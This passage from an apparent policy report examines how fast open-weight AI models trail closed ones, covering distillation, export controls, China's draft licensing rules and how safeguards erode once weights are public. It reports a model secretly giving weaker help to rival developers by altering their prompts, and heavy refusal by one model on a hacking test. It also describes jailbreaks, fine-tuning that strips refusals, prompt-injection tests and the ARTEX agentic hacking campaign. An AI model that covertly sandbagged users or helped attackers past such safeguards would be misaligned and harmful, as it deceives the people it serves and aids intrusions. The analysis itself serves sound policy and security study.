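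Distillation also gets around export controls, because the teacher model runs on American chips. Lambert considers this much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that export controls don't cover distillation on this scale. Anthropic argues that the controls still limit it because a distiller needs advanced chips. Training the student model does require them, especially for reinforcement learning, but a developer needs hardly any chips of its own to collect the teacher's answers.

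China's own chip production could eventually remove much of its labs' disadvantage. Like Amodei, Epoch expects limited chip production to hold China back for the next few years, but it thinks China's chances of catching up grow with time. If Chinese labs had a third as much compute as the leaders and copying still cut the compute they needed to a third, the formula would give no lag. In practice, they would still trail by the time it took to copy, until they started inventing better methods themselves. More compute would help with that too, since they could run more experiments.

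Export controls don't affect American open-weight developers. Amazon and Nvidia can buy as much compute as they are willing to pay for, so how far their open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends partly on how much they choose to spend and what they choose to publish.

### Stolen weights and withheld models

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would need compute only to run the model, not to train it. They could then distil it without limits or monitoring, using the full output probabilities, which paying customers never see. According to CNAS, American labs have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in guarding against disloyal employees. These measures don't stop distillation, however, because it doesn't require the weights.

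The Chinese labs are accused of using text written by Claude and OpenAI's models, not of stealing the models' weights. A government that did steal weights might not publish them, since that would reveal the theft and give rivals the same model. Theft could therefore end America's lead over China without improving the best open-weight model. If someone leaked the weights to the public, as happened with the first LLaMA, the closed labs would also lose their lead over open-weight models.

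A lab can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, more than three months before the public could use a model of that class. Alibaba's alleged campaign ended four days before that public release, so it presumably drew on weaker Claude models. If nobody can distil a new ability, the saving from distillation disappears and the formula's lag approaches 10.2 months. In July scaling01 extended the ECI trends and projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited launch in April 2026. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the lag could be anywhere from about 9 to 14 months.

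But Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop offering its models to programmers. Anthropic has tried to keep selling Claude while making it harder to distil. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

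A 99% cut in data would probably reduce the benefit of distillation by much less than 99%. Lambert estimated the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens. A 90% cut would leave 15 to 40 billion, still several times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, which might be enough to teach a model a narrow skill but probably not to improve it overall.

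Developers who distil from one company's model can also switch to another's. The Information reports, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, and relied heavily on Astra's output to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK stresses that nobody has verified this. If the report is true, Anthropic's defences protected Claude but may have done little to slow Anthropic's rivals. Even if every American lab had good defences, once one Chinese developer had distilled an ability into an open-weight model, the others could distil it from that model.

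### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader could also pull further ahead by using its own models for research. It has the strongest models before anyone else, and more compute to run them and test the ideas they generate. If this tripled the leader's effective compute and did nothing for its rivals, it would cancel a threefold compute saving from distillation and return the formula's lag to 10.2 months. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

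Anthropic has already chosen to limit this help for rivals. Willison (2026) quotes its June announcement that Fable 5 would secretly give less effective help to people developing competing frontier models, for example by altering their prompts. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic soon made the restrictions visible. The restrictions suggest that Fable 5 is at least somewhat useful for building frontier models, but they don't show how much it speeds up research at Anthropic.

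Trailing labs are getting similar help from their own models. MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. scaling01 rates Kimi K3 as equal to Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Better kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, which is especially useful to a lab that can't buy more.

If a follower always gets the same help some months after the leader, the lag needn't grow. The gap in capability at any given time would still grow, because the leader would make more progress in those months. The lag itself would grow only if experiments required so much compute that labs with less of it couldn't make full use of their AI researchers.

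The progress of individual labs up to July 2026 gives only weak support for a widening lead. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic improved by 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Z.ai improved by 16 and Moonshot by 14. But OpenAI, which also had far more compute than the Chinese labs, improved by only 14. If AI research had already given rich labs a large advantage, OpenAI should have been pulling away too. The frontier's earlier acceleration is also weak evidence, because Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, both of which Chinese labs soon adopted.

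## Whether the strongest open-weight models will go on being published

Computing power, copying and distillation determine how soon a lab can build a model as good as Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The lab then decides whether to let anyone download it. If Moonshot caught up with the American labs and kept the weights to itself, the frontier would have one more closed lab, and the best open-weight model would be no better than before.

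Suppose that developer i is ℓᵢ months behind the frontier when it finishes a model, and waits another dᵢ months before publishing the weights. The open-weight lag is the smallest total that any developer achieves:

L = min(ℓᵢ + dᵢ).

The lag between closed and open-weight models depends only on developers that publish. In a hypothetical case, three developers are two, six and ten months behind the closed labs. If they all publish immediately, the lag is two months. If the best of them waits three months, the lag is five. If it stops publishing, the lag is six, and if the second-best stops too, it is ten. So when a leading publisher closes its models, the effect depends on how good the next willing publisher is. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because developers learn from one another's published models, and those still publishing would have less to learn from.

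### Why companies publish their weights

Giving away an expensive model can make sense for a company that earns its money from something else. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more people run their own models. In March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab and other developers to build open models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers. A business that builds its products on Alibaba's free Qwen models may later rent Alibaba's machines to run them.

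Moonshot and DeepSeek have no such business behind them. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, publishing has won Chinese developers trust, brand recognition and users worldwide, at the cost of revenue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the policy analyst Webster (2026) adds that the attention helps start-ups find investors and staff. Publishing also eases their shortage of chips, since a company that can't serve all its customers while training its next model can let other firms serve some of them.

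Governments have their own reasons to encourage publication. Webster thinks Beijing likes having Chinese technology built into other countries' software, and may like seeing cheap Chinese models undercut the American companies that have the chips China can't buy. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness". But Webster warns against reading too much into this, because Xi asked for security and control in the same speech.

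Most of these motives weaken as a developer catches up. An unknown start-up that publishes a second-rate model gains a reputation and loses few sales. Once the start-up is famous and its model is among the best in the world, publishing adds less to its reputation and loses it much more revenue. Chip sellers are the exception, because a better free model increases demand for chips. A developer that catches up with the closed labs therefore has a strong reason to stop publishing its strongest models, unless it has something else to sell.

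Publishers also face a growing risk of being blamed when others misuse their models. According to the reporters Ding and Anderson, the security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. A government that wants to hold someone responsible will find DeepSeek more easily than the hackers.

### Companies that changed course

Meta has changed direction more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in an essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. According to Epoch AI's summary, his reasons included privacy, the safety benefits of letting many people examine a model, and the improvements outsiders would make to it. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping Behemoth, the very large open-weight model in its Llama 4 series, in favour of a closed model. In April 2026 it launched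 a closed model, Muse Spark, while planning to "eventually" offer open versions of its new generation. That August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower the barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times.

Baidu, by contrast, had committed itself to closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing the success of DeepSeek's R1 as a reason.

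Alibaba now keeps more of its best models closed. Ding and Anderson report that it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model in the autumn without the weights. They present this as part of a new caution among Chinese developers after the government proposed export controls in October. The proposal can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI had already noticed in April that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. Alibaba had probably begun to think its best models were worth more as a paid service.

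Moonshot still publishes the weights of its best models, most recently K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On 1 December, Amazon joined the companies that publish model weights by releasing Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far.

These reversals make any single company's policy a poor guide to the future, but the lag between closed and open-weight models has stayed roughly the same despite them. Meta published the leading open-weight model in July 2024, DeepSeek took the lead in January 2025, and Moonshot held it by the end of 2026. By the time Meta lost interest, other developers had already replaced it. The greater threat to publication is a decision that affects many developers at once. Because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government is in the best position to make such a decision.

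### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (IT之家's *商务部、科技部拟修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026)). The licence requirement would cover the core technology of the largest and best language models, including their weights, source code and architecture. It would apply to any model that meets at least one of three conditions. The table, based on ChinaTalk's analysis, shows which Chinese models met them when the draft appeared.

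| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation | None (the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters (weights) | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The last condition is the vaguest. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts, and a model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, the efficiency of its training or how much people use it, so a weak but popular model might need a licence.

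Accounts differ on how the conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data" that also have 2 trillion parameters or a place in the top ten. Important data is a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. On that reading, Moonshot could avoid the controls by showing that it had used no such data. But two law firms' analyses, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), list important data as a separate ground for control. The second adds that the draft makes exceptions for models that used very little important data, or only data that anyone could lawfully obtain, but that these exceptions don't free a model from the conditions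 on size and ability. The law firms' reading is more convincing, and it means that K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters are enough to bring the model under the draft.

A licence requirement would not necessarily stop companies from publishing their models. In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry told reporters that companies releasing restricted AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, in effect letting them export as soon as they file, and that technology already public would need no licence. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks it is unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice. Colville also expects that the paperwork could delay or prevent deals in which foreign cloud companies host the strongest Chinese models.

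The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, if the technology meets certain technical thresholds. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, so they wouldn't cover a banned model. It is unclear when a general-purpose model that can write good malware would fall under the ban. The risk of a ban gives developers a reason to remove hacking skills before publication, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro and Tencent did with Hy4.

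The draft also makes selling access easier than handing over weights. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API without an export licence, because the technology would stay in China. A developer that already wanted to close its best model for commercial reasons would also avoid having to apply for a licence.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately and applies until the final list comes into force: companies must register with the ministry before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say that this includes licensing a model's weights. It is less clear whether companies must register before posting weights publicly. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, but Akin wrote on 20 November that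 the range of activities companies must register was still unsettled. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold, 19 days after the requirement began. So the draft and the registration rule did not stop that release, whether or not Moonshot had to register it.

According to ChinaTalk, developers have a reason to hurry because anything they publish before the rules become final would be exempt. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro fits this explanation, but the company had published K3 just as openly in the summer, so it may have been following its usual practice.

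Beijing seems not to have decided yet. The consultation closed on 15 November, and two days later the state-run Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), defended the controls as a proposal that left most AI technology free to export. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes them as a proposal, but the law firm may have written it during the consultation. The state-owned China Telecom has released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, a seventh of the number that would require a licence, so its release shows that the state still tolerates open weights but is weak evidence about the largest models.

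The columnist Thorbecke is probably right when she says in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so now. Even if licences were granted automatically, the ministry would learn what developers were about to publish, and it could later make the licences harder to get.

### What might make Beijing close the largest models

Webster considers two dangers that might change Beijing's mind. He doubts the common suggestion that open models will help dissidents organise against the Communist Party, because anyone who wants to reach large numbers of Chinese citizens has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The strongest models also need hardware that can cost millions of dollars, and have some political censorship trained into their weights.

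He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could well change the government's mind, but wrote in August that they evidently hadn't yet. The October draft supports his view. The commerce ministry said malicious-code technology could endanger China and the world if non-state groups got hold of it. In early November, China's main economic planning agency also said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

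But the draft is also meant to protect Chinese industry, a purpose that fits less well with safety. China has used the same list to protect technologies in which it leads, such as rare-earth processing, and the ministry promises to remove technologies from it once they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense for protecting an industry, but it leaves older dangers uncovered, as Toner's frontier targets do. The top-ten condition has the same weakness. It covers a model only while fewer than ten others are better, so a dangerous ability could become freely exportable once it became common. The proposed ban on malicious-code technology is closer to a fixed-capability target.

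### The American debate

In July 2026 the Trump administration discussed whether to keep Chinese models out of the United States, but no general ban seems to have followed. In mid-October The Straits Times still described American sanctions as a possibility, and noted that Z.ai was offering its products through Amazon's cloud service. K3.1 Pro appeared on Hugging Face, an American site, in November.

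A ban on use would also do little to stop publication. The United States can forbid its companies to run Kimi, but Moonshot could still post the weights elsewhere, and criminals would still download them. Losing American users and the prestige they bring would give Moonshot less reason to publish, and over several years that might persuade some Chinese developers to close their models. It might equally persuade Beijing that open models are worth supporting as a way to win over other countries.

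The US government has more power over American publishers. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, on the basis that giving someone access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel, along with the department's claim to control an AI model as an item in its own right. The department had revoked the order by early July, according to a trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). It isn't clear that the same powers would apply to a company that published its weights for everyone. But if Amazon trained an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos, it couldn't assume that the government would allow the release.

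The American order restricted the use of a closed service, which the Chinese draft explicitly exempts. The Chinese draft would require a licence to export weights, but approval would be automatic if the developer is releasing them to everyone.

### Three possible futures

The lag would depend on whether developers keep publishing their best models, publish only weaker ones, or are barred by governments from publishing the strongest. Raschka's figures allow a rough comparison for a single day, 3 December 2026. The first row of the table shows the actual lag, and the others estimate it under different publishing policies.

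| Who publishes what | Best open-weight model | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as happened | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Only American companies | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Every developer withholds its newest model | Kimi K3 or similar | About 224 days |

The last figure assumes that Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as planned, and that no other developer's older model was better. All three figures leave out what developers learn from one another. Many American open models are adaptations of Chinese ones, so without Chinese releases they might fall further behind than Ergo is now.

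If publication continues, the lag will keep depending mainly on compute and distillation. Continued publication seems most likely for the next few releases, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the draft controls were pending and Beijing has promised to make such releases easy.

Publishing only weaker models would lengthen the lag by however long developers held the better ones back. Alibaba already does something like this, but the practice would have to become common to matter much. If developers instead removed particular skills from the models they publish, open-weight models could stay close behind in ordinary work while falling further behind in hacking. This is already partly happening, and a single lag for all abilities will become less informative if more developers follow Moonshot and Tencent.

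Governments could stop the strongest open-weight models from being published by refusing licences or forbidding publication. They would be most likely to do so after a seriously damaging attack. If only China had done so, the table suggests that open-weight models would have lagged closed ones by about six months instead of three. Any further growth in the lag would then depend on American companies.

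If both China and the United States closed their best models, developers elsewhere would set the lag. Suppose the best of them had a hundredth of the leaders' compute. With a threefold saving from distillation and copying, and effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, the formula used earlier for compute gives

ln(100/3) / ln(15) ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 15 months. Without any saving, the lag would be about 20 months. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that an agreement between the two countries could buy defenders a year or so more than they have now.

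Rules based on size would achieve less than that. A Chinese developer could avoid the size condition by giving its next model 1.9 trillion parameters, though the model might still meet one of the other conditions. Smaller models also keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that models on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within at most twelve months. This implies that if a government stopped only the largest models from being published, much smaller models would have the same abilities about a year later. It might take somewhat longer, because developers of small models could no longer distil from the largest open ones.

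## What happens to safeguards once the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, control over most of its safeguards passes to whoever runs a copy. That can be the developer, since Moonshot and DeepSeek sell access to their own models, another company that hosts the model for paying customers, or someone running it in private. A bank that runs Kimi for its staff will probably keep the safeguards and add a few, but a criminal running the same model has no reason to keep them.

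| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's service | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Developer decides | Host decides | User decides |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer decides | Host decides | Nobody is watching |
| Refusal training | Works, with gaps | Works, unless the host offers a stripped copy | User can remove it |
| Filtered training data | Works, with gaps | Works, with gaps | Works until someone trains the knowledge back in |
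| Withdrawal | Possible | Only the host can do it | Impossible |

### Who can still enforce what

Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can put classifiers around it. The French developer Mistral has released one, Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it does as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. A hospital could use Shieldstral to enforce its rules on an open-weight chatbot, but the classifier doesn't protect against someone who runs the chatbot to misuse it.

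Hosts can also monitor their customers, but a customer banned by one host can go to another that sells the same model. Some developers have a little influence over whether hosts monitor. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts of K3.1 Pro to sign an agreement with it, and Moonshot could make monitoring a condition. Z.ai can't require this of hosts of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use and sell the model almost without conditions.

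Nobody can monitor a private copy of a model. Casper proposes that researchers instead study publicly available models, for example by working out which original a modified copy came from. This could reveal which models are circulating with their safeguards removed, but not who uses them or what for.

A host can stop offering a model, but the downloaded copies remain. Weights spread in the same way as ordinary software, and ARTEX, a free hacking program that works with many language models, shows how little a withdrawal achieves. Its developer took the code down on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Nine days later, a group of spies began using it against more than 200 organisations, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

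Safeguards are also harder to repair once the weights are public. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such flaws for all their users at once. An open-weight developer can only publish a better version, and people who want to exploit the flaws will keep using the old one.

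Every copy of a released model comes with its refusal training, but that training mostly changes how the model responds to requests and leaves its knowledge in place. Fine-tuning can undo it with minimal cost and effort, according to Özcan and colleagues. By late 2025, Casper had found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

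Protections that serve the user last better after release than safeguards against misuse, which fail because they work against the person who controls the copy. One such protection is resistance to hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. CAISI, the American testing centre, tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 benefits from this resistance and has little reason to remove it.

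### How much the built-in refusals stop

Attackers may not need to remove an open-weight model's refusals. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it tested only the safeguards that Z.ai had built into the weights. It first made 30 openly malicious requests, on topics such as sabotage and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks it had tried. The jailbreak also tended to make the answers less detailed.

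CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten of the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. A working exploit is at least as useful to an attacker as an answer to one of the 30 questions, but the ExploitBench tasks contained no statement of harmful intent.

Better refusal training would not solve this, because security professionals also need exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a client's network. Anthropic handles this by vetting the organisations that use Mythos. The developer of GLM-5.2 can't vet the people who run private copies, so it has to choose between a model that refuses professionals and one that also helps criminals.

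The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The GLM-5.2 result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks had no stated harmful purpose and so resembled ExploitBench more than CAISI's 30 questions.

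In biology the two evaluations differ somewhat more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions and answered fewer of them than other Chinese models, but it answered many more than American models did, and in more detail. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its result doesn't show that they would have been useful.

The British institute met even less resistance. Its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", AISI writes. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, mostly when AISI asked it to work out how a compiled program functions, and AISI simply asked again. Suppose a model refuses a request one time in five, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses three times in a row is

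0.2³ = 0.008,

or less than 1%. On a closed service, repeated attempts at a forbidden task are exactly what monitoring looks for, and the developer can ban the account. With a private copy, nobody is counting.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated company network. They published this result on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, so the release can't explain why the safeguards were weak. Moonshot could still have put a classifier in front of the model, but either it hadn't done so or the classifier didn't work in the institutes' test.

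All these evaluations probably understate what a user could get the models to do, because none of the testers used a copy with its safeguards removed. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and describes its results as a lower bound.

### What attackers have done with DeepSeek

Hackers are already using open-weight models in real attacks. The best-documented case is the ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organisations. The security firm CrowdStrike described it in a report of 29 October 2026 and attributed it to Vapor Panda, a group it links to China.

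ARTEX connects a language model to hacking tools. A main agent hands work to planning and working agents, which record what they learn in a shared map of the target, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). If one way in fails, the agents try another. A human picks the targets and gives instructions when there are important decisions to make.

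Over 11 days from 17 October, Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller to attack foreign ministries, telephone companies, American defence firms and others in at least 14 countries. It is less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirmed that the group had installed backdoors at nine organisations and was active there after breaking in. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140, which includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attack worked.

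The model mainly made the attackers faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The techniques were familiar. To get into a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of the body's mail server directory, which contained keys that had probably not changed since. People remained in charge throughout, and a Google analyst told iTnews that there is still no evidence of hacking without a human in control (*ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*).

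CrowdStrike found that the campaign ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that it couldn't identify. The attackers misused a model whose weights are public, but it is unclear whether they needed the weights. Vapor Panda may have run DeepSeek on its own machines, rented it from a host or bought access from DeepSeek itself. If it bought access from DeepSeek, the company could have noticed the attacks and closed the account. In that case, a closed developer with equally poor monitoring would have let the same thing happen.

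Some ARTEX users relied on hosted models. Amazon's researchers recorded a campaign in which attackers stole other people's keys to AI services and used them to pay for the model that searched for more keys. Banning accounts is a clumsy defence, since the banned account belongs to a victim. A host can at least cancel a stolen key, but that would not stop someone running a private copy of a model.

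ARTEX is also a good test of the premise that attackers choose the least guarded model that is good enough, because it works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. An FBI alert of 13 November says that DeepSeek's Flash models dominate on attacker-controlled installations. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) quotes the reasons as their balance of capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, so the FBI has observed in criminal use what CAISI measured with ExploitBench.

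Low cost may matter as much as weak safeguards. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI estimated for its network tests, that would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because AISI's tests may have had a different mix of reading and writing, and the Flash models have their own prices. A government spy agency could easily afford $1,190, but the difference would matter to a small criminal group that attacks hundreds of targets.

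The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 gives a similar explanation in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm's chief analyst says that Chinese hackers would like to use Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get past. At the time, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3. That model is stronger than DeepSeek's, but the firm thinks it is too expensive for hackers to run. K3's weights are free to download, so in this case the cost of running the model did more to deter attackers than its safeguards.

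Safeguards on closed models deter some attackers but don't stop all of them. The security firm TeamT5 found that one group had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another firm, CyCraft, found that a seller of hacking software had consulted ChatGPT while attacking a Western think tank. When OpenAI and Anthropic learn of such misuse, they can ban the users and retune their classifiers.

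The evidence on hacking therefore shows that attackers favour cheap, weakly guarded models that happen to have public weights, but it doesn't yet show that a major attack depended on downloading the weights. The Internet Watch Foundation's findings on sexual images of children are better evidence that some offenders want a model they can run offline. Hackers would have the same reason to download DeepSeek's models if the company began to police its own service.

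### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Because anyone with the weights can undo a model's refusals, several research groups have tried to make models that lack dangerous abilities or are hard to retrain.

The simplest approach is to filter the training data. If a developer removes documents about making pathogens more dangerous before training begins, the model never learns their contents, so an attacker would have to find suitable material and teach it to the model through fine-tuning. Casper took part in a 2025 study of this method, *Deep Ignorance*, with researchers from Eleuther, AISI and Oxford. He reports that filtering out biological hazards made models about ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after the main training. He calls the study a proof of concept and says filtering accurately at full scale is very hard.

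Suppose, for example, that a developer has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous (these numbers are invented). Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Removed | 99,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Left in the training data | 1,000 | 989,901,000 |

The filter removes about a hundred harmless documents for every dangerous one and still lets a thousand dangerous ones through. Losing harmless documents would matter less if the losses were random, but a filter for weapons biology will mostly remove ordinary virology by mistake, so the model may become worse at helping doctors. A second, more careful check of the ten million flagged documents could recover many of the harmless ones, but it would not find the thousand dangerous ones that the first filter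 missed.

Filtering also leaves a model's general abilities intact, as intended, so a capable model can apply them to documents that a user supplies. A model that has never read a paper on viruses may still explain it when someone pastes it in or connects the model to a search engine. The attacker has to know which documents to look for, which is a real obstacle for a novice but not for a trained biologist.

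A different approach is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has little effect. Developers can do this by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until those attacks make slow progress. Casper, who has worked on such methods, says that progress has been very limited. At the time of his talk in late 2025, the best of them withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. A tenfold improvement, from 200 steps to 2,000, would probably deter a hobbyist but not a government. A model that resists all retraining would also be of little use to businesses that want to fine-tune it for their own work, which is a common reason for wanting open weights.

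Modular training might let developers withhold dangerous knowledge from the public without removing it for everyone. If a model stored its knowledge of a dangerous subject in a separate part of its weights, the developer could publish the rest and offer the complete model to vetted users. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei says that research on modular training by Anthropic and the software firm AE Studio may be promising, but he gives no results. Before anyone relied on the method, developers would need to test whether the published part lacks the dangerous knowledge, since related facts could end up elsewhere in the weights. They would also need to test how much fine-tuning it takes to restore that knowledge, a test that filtered models have to pass too.

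Casper also mentions split deployment, in which a developer publishes most of a model's layers but keeps a few on its own servers. Nobody could run the model without the developer, so the developer could monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. But users would again depend on the developer's service, and might have to send it data they wanted to keep private. It is also unclear how hard it would be to reconstruct the missing layers, and Casper lists security and efficiency among the open problems. If split deployment worked, the result would be much closer to a closed model than to Kimi or DeepSeek.

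### Chinese developers' trimmed models

In November 2026, Tencent and Moonshot trimmed the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to Beijing's proposed export ban on malicious-code technology. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also cited safety, saying that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm.

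Z.ai had handled GLM-5.3 differently in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During that time, vetted security firms evaluated the model, and Z.ai alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems. Any fixes those organisations made remain in place, but once the two weeks were over, anyone could download the model and remove any refusals Z.ai had strengthened.

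Trimming the model's abilities should last longer than that, but so far the effect looks small. On Moonshot's internal security test, the published K3.1 Pro fails twice as often as the unrestricted version but still solves most of the tasks that version can. Moonshot also reports an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro that is more than twice what the British and American institutes measured for K3. If the two scores are comparable and Moonshot's is for the published version, the trimmed model is far better at writing exploits than K3, the untrimmed model it replaced.

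Moonshot may have trimmed so little because hacking is hard to separate from programming. A programmer looking for a flaw to fix does much the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit, at least until they find it. Dangerous biology is a narrower subject, and a model can be good at chemistry or medicine without most of it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows a rough check of the overlap between hacking and programming, because it includes results on both ExploitBench and PortBench for four of the models.

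| Model | Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Translating programs (PortBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 42% |

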